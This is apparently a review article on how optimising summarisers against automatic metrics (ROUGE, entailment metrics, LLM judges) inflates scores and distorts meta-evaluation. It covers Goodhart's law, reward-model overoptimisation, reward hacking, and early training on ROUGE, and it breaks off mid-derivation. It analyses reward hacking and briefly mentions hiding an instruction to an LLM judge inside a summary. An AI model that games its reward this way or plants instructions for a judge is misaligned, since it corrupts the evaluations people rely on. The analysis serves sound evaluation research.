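# Does optimising summaries against an automatic metric distort the evaluation of that metric?

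## How summaries and their metrics are evaluated, and where the circle arises

Automatic summarisation uses a computer program to condense a text, such as a news article, a patent or a scientific paper, into a short one that keeps the important content. Judging the result is hard because a single article has many acceptable summaries, and a bad summary can fail in unrelated ways, such as leaving out the main event, getting a fact wrong or reading as disconnected fragments. Human readers can weigh all this, but doing so takes time and money, so researchers rely on automatic metrics, which are programs that score a summary's quality. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025, about a fifth of them on summarisation, and found automatic metrics in roughly 95%. Human evaluation appeared in 43% of the papers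 from 2025.

Developers also use metrics to train summarisers, to pick the best of several outputs and to clean training data. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, observes that an evaluation metric and a reward model (the program that supplies the training signal in reinforcement learning) do the same work, since both score the quality of generated text. When developers use the same metric to build and evaluate a summariser, a higher score may mean that the summaries are better, or only that training has pushed them towards whatever the metric rewards.

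Researchers also test the metrics themselves by comparing their scores with human ratings. If the summaries in such a test come from systems developed using a metric, the test may misstate how well that metric tracks human judgement.

### What the metrics compute

The most familiar metric is ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004. It compares a system's output with a reference summary, a human-written summary of the same text, and counts the word sequences that the two share. A sequence of *n* consecutive words is an n-gram; ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. Write $c_S(g)$ for the number of times the n-gram $g$ occurs in the system's summary and $c_R(g)$ for the number of times it occurs in the reference. The overlap is

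$$O_n = \sum_g \min\big(c_S(g),\, c_R(g)\big)$$

and from it come precision (the share of the summary's n-grams that match), recall (the share of the reference's n-grams that the summary recovers) and their harmonic mean, F1, which is the figure most papers report:

$$P_n = \frac{O_n}{\sum_g c_S(g)}, \qquad R_n = \frac{O_n}{\sum_g c_R(g)}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-}n = \frac{2P_nR_n}{P_n+R_n}$$

Suppose the reference is "the court rejected the appeal on Monday", which has seven words and six word pairs. Here are the scores of three possible summaries:

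| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| appeal the Monday court the rejected on | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| the court granted the appeal on Monday | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Judges dismissed the challenge on Monday | 0.46 | 0.18 |

The scrambled line contains the same seven words as the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is perfect, but its ROUGE-2 is zero because none of its word pairs occurs in the reference. The fluent and accurate paraphrase at the bottom shares only "the", "on" and "Monday" with the reference. Those three matches, out of six words in the paraphrase and seven in the reference, give a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.43 and an F1 of 0.46. The middle line reverses the court's decision but still scores higher than the paraphrase on both measures. A third common variant, ROUGE-L, scores the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

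Learned metrics use a trained model to avoid relying on exact wording. BERTScore, for example, turns each word of the summary and the reference into a vector that depends on its context, matches the most similar vectors and computes a score from their similarity, so "rejected" and "dismissed" can count as near-matches. Other learned metrics are trained directly on human ratings. One of these, S3, takes ROUGE scores among its inputs, so anyone who tunes a summariser for ROUGE is also tuning it for part of S3.

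Factual consistency metrics are meant to measure whether the source text supports the summary, and most of them do without a reference. Many use entailment models, which estimate whether one sentence follows from another. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) describes how SummaC, a metric of this type, works: it scores every pair of a document sentence $d$ and a summary sentence $s$ for entailment, $e(d,s)$, keeps the best-supporting document sentence for each summary sentence, and averages:

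$$\text{score}(D,S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max_{d \in D} e(d,s)$$

Other metrics use question answering. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) describes how they generate questions about key phrases in the summary, have a model answer them from the source document, and check the answers against the summary. Questions can also be drawn from the source, as in *LongSumEval* (2026), which defines coverage as the fraction of these questions that can be answered from the summary.

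An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or rank outputs, often for several qualities at once. It needs no reference and no special training. Yang and colleagues found LLM judges in under 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, but only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the judge against human evaluation. The quality of these judges varies considerably. *SLMJury* (2026) reports a correlation with expert ratings of 0.38 for a LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters, 0.10 for one with 3 billion and about zero for one with 1 billion. Gehrmann asked several much stronger models whether articles supported their summaries, using 7,793 examples with human answers. Their correlations were between 0.42 and 0.50, compared with 0.59 for a metric that other researchers had trained for this task. *SAUCE* (2026) warns that LLM judges often miss specific contradictions when the text is fluent.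 *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), with more than 94,000 judgements, found a bias towards machine-written summaries over human ones, which grew stronger as the two shared fewer words. This bias is a concern when the judge and the summariser are the same model or closely related ones.

### How researchers test a metric

Testing a metric is called meta-evaluation. Researchers collect summaries from several systems, have people rate them, run the metric on the same summaries and correlate the two sets of scores.

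*SummEval* (2021), by Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, introduced a dataset that is often used in this work. It contains 1,600 summaries, produced by 16 summarisation systems from 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence (whether the sentences build on one another), consistency (whether the article supports the claims), fluency (whether each sentence is well formed) and relevance (whether the content is the important content). Agreement among the experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was only 0.41 after the first round. It rose to 0.71 after they saw each other's scores and reviewed the summaries on which one expert differed widely from the others. The crowd workers' average ratings had almost no correlation with the experts'. Despite these disagreements, the dataset remains in use. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge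 Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) tests 17 LLM judges on the same 1,600 summaries.

The usual measure of agreement is Kendall's tau, which looks at pairs. Take every pair of systems and ask whether the metric and the human ratings put them in the same order. If $P$ pairs come out in the same order, $Q$ in opposite orders, and $T$ and $U$ are ties in only one of the two rankings, then

$$\tau = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+T)(P+Q+U)}}$$

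Without ties, tau is the share of agreeing pairs minus the share of disagreeing pairs. A tau of 1 means identical rankings, 0 is the expected value for random rankings, and 0.25 means that the metric reverses the human order in 37.5% of pairs. On SummEval, Fabbri and colleagues measured a tau of 0.25 between ROUGE-1 and the experts for coherence, 0.53 for consistency, 0.52 for fluency and 0.41 for relevance. ROUGE-L did much worse, with 0.07 for coherence and 0.15 for consistency. More recently, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 metrics and a set of LLM judges on seven datasets in *LLM-ReSum*. They found weak or even negative correlations for word-overlap metrics, and clearly higher ones for LLM judges and for metrics that use models built for the task.

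A correlation can describe agreement at either of two levels, and a metric may do well at one and badly at the other. Suppose there are $N$ systems and $M$ articles. Let $\bar{x}_i$ be the metric's average score for system $i$ over all the articles, $\bar{z}_i$ the average human score for the same system, and $r_j$ the correlation between metric scores and human scores across the $N$ summaries of article $j$. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, define

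$$r_{\text{SYS}} = \operatorname{corr}\big((\bar{x}_1,\dots,\bar{x}_N),\ (\bar{z}_1,\dots,\bar{z}_N)\big), \qquad r_{\text{SUM}} = \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_M}{M}$$

System-level correlation, $r_{\text{SYS}}$, averages each system's scores over all articles and then compares the metric's ranking of the systems with the human ranking. Summary-level correlation, $r_{\text{SUM}}$, compares the two rankings of the summaries for each article and then averages over articles. For example, suppose human raters prefer system A to system B by one point on each of three articles, while the metric scores A one point lower on two articles and five points higher on the third. A has the higher average from both the humans and the metric, so the system-level tau is 1. But the metric ordered the summaries correctly for only one article in three, so the summary-level tau is −0.33. Such a metric can still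 be used for a leaderboard, which ranks systems, but not for a training procedure that compares outputs for the same article. Gehrmann therefore argues that tests of reward models should report agreement on individual outputs.

These correlations are less reliable than tables of them suggest. When Deutsch and colleagues resampled both the systems and the articles in SummEval, the 95% confidence interval for the system-level tau of ROUGE-2 ran from −0.09 to 0.84, which means ROUGE-2 could put anywhere from 9% to 54% of system pairs in the wrong order. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) later found that the average improvement researchers reported was 0.5 points of ROUGE-1 on the usual scale from 0 to 100. They then recomputed tau for ROUGE-1 using only pairs of systems within 0.5 points of each other. It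 fell from 0.45 to 0.08 on SummEval, and from 0.73 to 0.0 on REALSumm, a similar dataset with 25 systems. Few pairs are that close, so these estimates are rough, but it is plausible that most of the agreement over all pairs came from easy comparisons between systems of very different quality.

A metric's correlation with human judgement can also change with the set of summaries used to measure it. REALSumm chose summaries that covered a range of metric scores, while SummEval sampled them at random. Deutsch and colleagues found higher correlations and narrower confidence intervals on REALSumm, and they suspect that a deliberate mix of good and bad summaries is easier to rank.

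### How a metric comes to shape what it scores

In reinforcement learning, the summariser writes a summary, the metric scores it, and training updates the model's weights to make high-scoring summaries more likely. This score is called the reward. Training articles usually come with reference summaries, so even ROUGE, which compares a summary with a reference, can be used as the reward, and for several years it was a standard choice.

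Best-of-N selection leaves the weights alone: the system generates N candidates for an article and keeps the one that the metric scores highest. For a new article nobody has written a reference, so the metric has to work without one. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding gets round this by letting the candidates stand in as references for each other. From a set of candidates $C$ it picks the one that the metric $\mathcal{M}$ rates as most similar to the rest on average:

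$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C}\ \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y' \in C}\mathcal{M}(y, y')$$

Current systems also revise their summaries. In the procedure of Nguyen and colleagues, an LLM judge rates a draft from 1 to 5 on clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. If any rating falls below a threshold, the summariser writes a new version using the judge's comments. This repeats until every rating meets the threshold. If no version passes within a fixed number of rounds, the procedure returns the one whose lowest rating is highest, which is best-of-N selection over drafts.

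Developers can also apply a metric even earlier, to the training data. They may score a large collection of articles paired with summaries and train only on the highest-scoring pairs, or they may use the scores to match a better summary with a worse one and train the model to favour the better one. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* uses the second method with several metrics at once.

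Tuning by repeated comparison also optimises summaries against a metric, but it is easy to overlook because it needs no special algorithm. Deutsch and colleagues note that researchers use metrics during development to decide which ideas work. A team that tries thirty versions of a model and publishes the one with the best ROUGE has used the metric to select among whole systems instead of single summaries. SummEval, one of the field's main tests of ROUGE, includes summaries that ROUGE helped to produce. Where several variants of a model were available, SummEval focused on the one with the highest ROUGE-L. At least three of the systems whose outputs people rated for it (RNES, Fast-abs-rl and ROUGESal) had also been trained with ROUGE as part of the reward.

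Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, a paper on machine translation, gave the general situation a name and a definition. Metric interference is the use of the same metric, or a related one, both to shape outputs and to evaluate them. Normally a metric $\mathcal{M}$ computes a score $\hat{q}$ from an input $x$, the model's output $h(x)$ and a reference $r$:

$$\hat{q} = \mathcal{M}(x,\, h(x),\, r)$$

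Under interference the output itself depends on a metric $\mathcal{M}'$:

$$\hat{q} = \mathcal{M}(x,\, h(x;\mathcal{M}'),\, r)$$

The interfering metric, $\mathcal{M}'$, is the one that helped to shape the outputs. If $\mathcal{M}'$ is $\mathcal{M}$, the metric is used to score outputs that it helped to shape. The definition also covers the case where $\mathcal{M}'$ is a different metric whose errors resemble those of $\mathcal{M}$, perhaps because both learned from similar data. A held-out metric, which developers use only for evaluation and not for training or selection, therefore helps to the extent that its errors differ from those of $\mathcal{M}'$.

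Interference is direct when the system uses the metric to choose among outputs at generation time, as in best-of-N selection, MBR decoding and the revision loop. It is indirect when the metric affects the training data or the model's weights, $h(x;\theta(\mathcal{M}))$, as in data filtering, preference training and reinforcement learning. Tuning by repeated comparison fits best with the indirect kind, since developers use the metric to choose the system, not individual summaries. Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort evaluation more, and their translation experiments comparing MBR decoding with data filtering supported this.

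### Inflated scores and altered correlations

Interference raises two questions that discussions often conflate. The first is whether the optimised system's score is inflated, meaning it has risen by more than the improvement in quality justifies. The second is whether a metric's measured agreement with humans changes when the test set includes summaries optimised against that metric.

Scores can be inflated even when the summaries improve. Human evaluators preferred the revised summaries of Nguyen and colleagues in 89% of cases, so their loop brought a real gain, but the judge's ratings could still have risen by more than that gain deserved. Comparing two different systems cannot establish inflation, because they differ in too many other ways. In SummEval, Fast-abs-rl, which had ROUGE-L as a reward, scored higher on ROUGE-L than an older system called Pointer Generator (0.381 against 0.360),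 but experts rated its coherence lower (2.38 against 3.29). ROUGESal, also trained on a ROUGE reward, beat Pointer Generator on both measures. Establishing inflation requires comparing the same system with and without the optimisation, using a judgement of quality that does not come from the interfering metric.

Optimising for a metric can inflate its scores without reducing its agreement with human ratings. For example, if four systems have human ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and metric scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40, tau is 1. Someone then optimises the weakest system for the metric without making it any better. If its inflated score is 15, the ranking holds and tau is still 1. If its score rises to 35, it overtakes two better systems and tau drops to 0.33. If all four teams optimise and every system scores 25 points above its original score, all the scores are badly inflated but tau is 1 again.

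Agreement can also fall without any inflation. If optimisation really improves every system until all of them score close together near the top of the scale, only hard comparisons remain. The correlation then falls for the same reason that it fell for the close pairs of Deutsch and colleagues. Statisticians call this drop in correlation over a narrow band of scores range restriction. Agreement can instead rise if one system improves so much that it becomes easy to tell apart from the others.

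A changed correlation is not necessarily wrong, either. Someone ranking systems that were all trained against ROUGE needs to know how well ROUGE agrees with human raters on such systems, even if the agreement is low. A high correlation measured on systems that were not trained against ROUGE would mislead them. That correlation is the relevant one for comparing systems that never used the metric, where the figure from ROUGE-trained systems would be misleading.

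## What theory predicts when a metric becomes the target

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For summarisation, Goodhart's law would mean that ROUGE or an LLM judge tracks quality reasonably well until developers start optimising for it. Most of the theory is about reward models, but Gehrmann argues that these serve the same function as metrics, so the theory largely applies to metrics too.

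*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In one, regressional Goodhart, a score reflects quality plus noise, so choosing the highest score selects for both. For example, if the reference says that a court "rejected" an appeal, ROUGE favours a summary with "rejected" over an equally good one with "dismissed".

In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds among ordinary outputs fails among extreme ones. Among summaries of two to four sentences, the longer ones usually cover more of the article, so a metric that rewards length works well. A system optimised much harder for that metric ends up copying the whole article. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. It is fairly easy to correct for noise within the familiar range but hard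 to anticipate a sharp change outside it.

Causal Goodhart arises when a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. If careful summarisers tend to give exact dates, a learned metric may come to reward dates, even though adding them to a careless summary does not make it careful. In adversarial Goodhart, someone exploits the metric on purpose, for example by hiding an instruction to the LLM judge in the summary.

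*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* questions whether Goodhart's original law was about the regressional kind, and argues that the adversarial category is too broad to be useful. The first objection matters here because noise alone makes a score exaggerate an improvement but doesn't make the metric harmful to follow.

### A model with nothing but noise

Write $Q$ for the true quality of a summary, $E$ for the metric's error and $M$ for the score:

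$$M = Q + E$$

Let $Q$ and $E$ be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use a general version of this model. The variance of $M$ is 2, and its covariance with $Q$ is just the variance of $Q$, which is 1. The correlation is therefore

$$\operatorname{corr}(M,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2 \times 1}} = 0.71$$

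Now apply best-of-N selection with 16 candidates for each article. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77 on average. $M$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the winners' average score is $1.77 \times \sqrt{2} = 2.5$. To find their quality, use the expected value of $Q$ at a given score $m$:

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid M=m] = m\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Q)}{\operatorname{Var}(Q)+\operatorname{Var}(E)} = \frac{m}{2}$$

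True quality has risen by 1.25, so half of the gain in score is error. The selected summaries are better on average, and nobody has gamed the metric.

The share of the gain that is real is the square of the correlation, here $0.71^2 = 0.5$. At the correlations of 0.42 to 0.50 that Gehrmann measured for strong LLM judges, it would be 18% to 25%. These percentages are rough, because the correlations come from yes-or-no human answers, and noise in those answers also lowers a correlation.

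Next, suppose that someone tests the metric on the winners alone. Their scores lie close together. The variance of the largest of 16 standard normal draws is 0.295, so the variance of $M$ falls from 2 to $2 \times 0.295 = 0.59$. Quality equals $M/2$ plus a remainder with variance 0.5, which selection on $M$ leaves untouched. Among the winners, then,

$$\operatorname{Var}(Q) = \frac{0.59}{4} + 0.5 = 0.65, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(M,Q) = \frac{0.59}{2} = 0.295$$

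$$\operatorname{corr}(M,Q) = \frac{0.295}{\sqrt{0.59 \times 0.65}} = 0.48$$

The correlation has dropped from 0.71 to 0.48, although the metric makes the same kind of error as before. This effect is called range restriction. It also complicates the dispute over how metrics behave on high-scoring summaries, which the later section on testing metrics with optimised outputs discusses. Stricter selection lowers the correlation further, but slowly. It is 0.38 when only the top 10% of all outputs by score remain, and 0.30 when only the top 1% remain.

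Most test sets mix systems, so suppose that half of the summaries are winners and half are unselected. The variance of the mixture is the average of the two groups' variances plus a quarter of the squared difference between their means. The covariance works the same way, with the product of the two differences replacing the square:

$$\operatorname{Var}(M) = \frac{2+0.59}{2} + \frac{2.5^2}{4} = 2.86, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(Q) = \frac{1+0.65}{2} + \frac{1.25^2}{4} = 1.21$$

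$$\operatorname{Cov}(M,Q) = \frac{1+0.295}{2} + \frac{2.5 \times 1.25}{4} = 1.43, \qquad \operatorname{corr}(M,Q) = \frac{1.43}{\sqrt{2.86 \times 1.21}} = 0.77$$

The metric now looks better than it did on unselected outputs, because the selected outputs are better and score higher, and the gap between the two groups is easy to detect. However, half of the selected outputs' gain in score does not reflect better quality.

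For contrast, imagine a summariser that has learned a stock phrase which adds 2.5 to every score and nothing to quality. Mixed half and half with ordinary outputs, its summaries raise the variance of $M$ to $2 + 2.5^2/4 = 3.56$ and leave the variance of $Q$ and the covariance at 1:

$$\operatorname{corr}(M,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3.56 \times 1}} = 0.53$$

| Test set | Correlation of score and quality |
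|---|---|
| Unselected outputs | 0.71 |
| Best-of-16 winners only | 0.48 |
| Half unselected, half winners | 0.77 |
| Half unselected, half with 2.5 points of pure error | 0.53 |
| Only outputs with 2.5 points of pure error | 0.71 |

In the last row, every summary gets the same false bonus, so the correlation doesn't change, as with the four teams that all optimised. Now suppose half the summaries are optimised, and optimisation adds 2.5 to each one's score and a fixed amount to its quality. The correlation stays at 0.71 if the gain in quality is about 0.64, roughly a quarter of the rise in score. The metric looks better than before if the gain is larger, and worse if it is smaller.

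### Where more optimisation begins to hurt

In this model, quality keeps rising as long as the score does. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that this also holds without the independence assumption, provided that quality and error are jointly normal and quality varies more than error. As selection becomes stricter, the correlation between score and quality among the surviving outputs falls to zero, while their expected quality grows without limit. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. Over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after quality has stalled or begun to fall, requires different conditions.

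The effect that theory predicts does occur in practice. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it without paying for human labels by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the gold model's preference labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, using best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold model's scores for the results.

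They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the system's outputs had moved from those of the starting model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probability $\pi(y)$ of each output under the optimised system with its probability $\pi_0(y)$ at the start:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

For best-of-N selection this equals $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or 1.8 for 16 candidates and 10 for 60,000. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score followed

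$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha' - \beta' \log d)$$

The constants depend on the proxy and the method. The first curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks at $d = e^{\alpha'/\beta' - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance. Larger proxies and more training data generally gave better gold scores and less over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in the initial slope to regressional Goodhart, and the eventual decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, as the outputs leave the range on which the proxy was trained.

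The researchers fitted these formulas to data rather than deriving them from theory. They chose the best-of-N curve using up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve, however, cannot hold near the origin, where its slope is infinite. Distances are also not comparable between methods, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model for the same improvement. The gold model is a stand-in for people, so this design cannot detect errors it shares with the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits systems trained directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model, when GPT-4's verdicts are the measure of quality. The next section covers best-of-N curves for summaries judged by humans.

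Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of training data can support. They assume that true quality is normally distributed and that the proxy knows only the results of $m$ pairwise comparisons. With a divergence budget of $K$, the best achievable gain then grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log m,\ K\}}$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, further optimisation has no more information to draw on and risks overfitting the proxy. Experiments tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. When the labels contained no noise, $\sqrt{\log m}$, where $m$ is the number of comparisons, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain, although for the smallest proxy $\log m$ did almost as well. Returns to data are slow,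 since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log m}$ by only 40%. This suggests a fairly low limit on useful optimisation against a metric trained on a few thousand human ratings.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) derives a more general result called Goldilocks' law. For any amount of information about the true goal, there is a proxy that improves on the status quo if the optimiser's capabilities are limited enough, but optimising an imperfect proxy with sufficient capability leads to catastrophe. The setting is far removed from summarisation, but it shows the same pattern of improvement followed by decline.

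### Heavy tails and uneven errors

One possible cause of the decline is occasional enormous errors. Suppose that a summary scores 10 in the normal model. The likeliest explanation is a quality of 5 and an error of 5, because two moderately rare events are more probable than one extremely rare event. If errors have a heavy tail, the likeliest explanation is instead an ordinary summary with one huge error. Formally, an error $E$ is heavy-tailed if

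$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\,\Pr(E > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

which means that large errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential rate.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that selecting outputs by an imperfect metric can lose all its benefit. If the metric's error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of outputs above a score threshold returns to that of unselected outputs as the threshold rises. If the error is independent but its tail is light enough, average quality instead rises without limit, assuming that quality has no upper bound. They also show that a penalty on KL divergence, which developers often add to keep a system near its starting point, gives no protection against heavy-tailed error. A system can greatly raise its average score while its divergence stays close to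 zero, by writing as before nearly all the time and very rarely producing an output with an extremely high score.

Best-of-N selection is less exposed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the winner's expected score grows only as a power of $\log N$. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that score and quality can still become negatively correlated among the top outputs when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality. For such errors, they suggest a rule of thumb: if a metric's overall correlation with quality is $\rho$, it should not be used to select a smaller fraction of outputs than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$. At $\rho = 0.99$ that is the top 14%, and at 0.9 the top 48%. At 0.71 it is about 100%, so any selection might backfire.

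It is doubtful how far this applies to summary metrics. ROUGE cannot exceed 1, and a judge may be limited to marks from 1 to 5, so rare, enormous scores are impossible. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward can prevent the catastrophic outcome, but they warn that clipping rewards could make them a worse match for the true goal. A bounded metric can also give bad summaries its top score, as ROUGE-1 does with a scrambled copy of the reference. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse a case where quality has an upper limit and errors are exponential. Past a certain threshold, expected quality stops improving, and the metric's correlation with quality among the remaining outputs is exactly zero.

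Heavy tails do not obviously explain the results of Gao and colleagues either. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. If errors were also independent of output quality, light tails should have ruled out any decline. They conclude that the errors are not independent, and that outputs with large errors also tend to be worse.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows how little it takes. Its setting is problems with correct and incorrect answers, but faithful and unfaithful summaries fit equally well. Let the metric's scores be normal in both groups, with mean $\mu_f$ and standard deviation $\sigma_f$ for faithful summaries, and $\mu_u$ and $\sigma_u$ for unfaithful ones. Selection first helps and then hurts when

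$$\mu_f > \mu_u \quad \text{and} \quad \sigma_u > \sigma_f$$

Faithful summaries score higher on average, but the scores of unfaithful ones are more erratic and so supply more of the extremes. The best unfaithful candidate catches up with the best faithful one at roughly

$$N^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_f-\mu_u)^2}{2(\sigma_u-\sigma_f)^2}\right)$$

Suppose half of the candidates are faithful, with scores that have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the other half are unfaithful, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. Faithful candidates then make up 66% of those scoring above 1, 50% of those above 3, 26% of those above 4 and 7% of those above 5. The formula puts the crossover at about 7 candidates, but at about 3,000 if the unfaithful group's standard deviation is 1.25. The crossover is an approximation, not the exact best choice of $N$, but it is very sensitive to this standard deviation.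 Two metrics with similar overall correlations could therefore behave very differently under selection, and an ordinary meta-evaluation contains few of the high-scoring summaries that would reveal the difference. *Whether or Where?* (2026) accordingly compares score rank with true quality inside the pool of candidates, which requires labelled outcomes.

The effect of optimising a metric depends on which outputs the metric misjudges, as well as by how much. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses exact calculations in a toy world of five possible outputs, where the starting system has a true reward of 0.31. The first proxy overrates two bad outputs that the system rarely produces. Unrestricted optimisation against it raises the true reward to about 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40, while a method that can change the system only in limited ways ends at 0.60. The second proxy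 makes its largest error on an output that the system already produces often, and the limited method also does badly, reaching a true reward of 0.04 while the proxy score is 0.87. Keeping a summariser close to its starting point therefore helps only if the metric is reliable on the summaries it already writes.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Could a metric be imperfect and still never mislead an optimiser? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, answer with a strict definition. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its outputs. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average true reward of policy $\pi$ and $\tilde{J}(\pi)$ for its average proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies that the two rewards put in opposite orders:

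$$\tilde{J}(\pi) < \tilde{J}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi) > J(\pi')$$

Their example of a cleaning robot can be adapted to summaries of an article that contains three facts, A, B and C. A summary earns one point of true quality for each fact it includes. A metric that checks only for A is hackable, because it ranks a summary with A alone above one with both B and C. A metric that checks for A and B can miss differences in quality between two summaries, but it never strictly reverses their order.

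That safety disappears once the summariser can act at random. Suppose one system includes only A in half of its summaries and nothing in the rest, while another always includes C alone. The metric checking A and B gives them 0.5 and 0, but their true averages are 0.5 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. For any finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies do exist. Language models normally choose their words at random, so the result for all policies is the relevant one for training. Choosing among a fixed list of finished systems is closer to the finite case, although ROUGE is not guaranteed to be one of the unhackable proxies.

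The proof assumes a finite environment and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. More importantly, it shows only that hacking is possible, not that it is likely. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable proxy may never cause problems in practice, because training may never find the policies that exploit it.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) considers their standard too restrictive and starts from proxies that a sensible developer might use. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out the resulting definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward on the outputs of a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Hacking is possible if the policy $\tilde{\pi}^*$ that maximises the proxy does worse than the reference on the true reward:

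$$J(\tilde{\pi}^*) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

For a summariser, the natural reference is the same system before optimisation. By this standard, the best-of-16 winners in the normal model do not count as hacking, even though half of their reported gain is false. On a curve of the kind that Gao and colleagues fitted, hacking begins only after the entire true gain has disappeared, well beyond the peak, so inflation begins long before hacking in this sense.

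Optimising one metric does not guarantee a good score on another. *Beyond Surrogates* (Pu, Lian and Chen, 2026) studies how far a system that is nearly optimal on one metric can fall short on another, in classification and ranking rather than text. A classifier can have the best possible accuracy and still rank items as badly as possible, because accuracy ignores the order of items on the same side of the threshold. Optimising the ranking is safer, since a perfect ranking also permits the best accuracy. If something similar holds for summaries, even a very high score on a metric that ignores an aspect of quality, such as word order, does not show that a summary is good in that respect.

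## Experiments that optimised summaries for ROUGE

Between 2017 and 2022, several research groups trained summarisers on ROUGE, or selected summaries by it, and then asked people to judge the results. Training on ROUGE alone made the summaries clearly worse. Milder optimisation sometimes improved them, though how much depended on whether people compared the summaries with the reference or with the article.

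### Training on ROUGE alone

Most neural summarisers first learn by imitation. Given an article $x$ and the opening words of its reference summary $y^*$, the model learns to assign a high probability to the reference's next word. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{ML}} = -\sum_t \log p(y^*_t \mid y^*_1,\dots,y^*_{t-1},x)$$

where ML stands for maximum likelihood. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, saw two problems with this. During training the model always continues a correct text, but in use it has to continue its own, so its mistakes accumulate. The loss also makes little allowance for a good summary that puts the same points in other words or in another order. They therefore trained a model directly on ROUGE-L, using a method called self-critical training.

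For each training article, the model writes two summaries. In the first, $\hat{y}$, it picks the most probable word at every step. In the second, $y^s$, it draws each word at random according to the probabilities. ROUGE-L compares both with the reference and gives them the rewards $r(\hat{y})$ and $r(y^s)$. The loss is

$$L_{\text{RL}} = \big(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\big)\sum_t \log p(y^s_t \mid y^s_1,\dots,y^s_{t-1},x)$$

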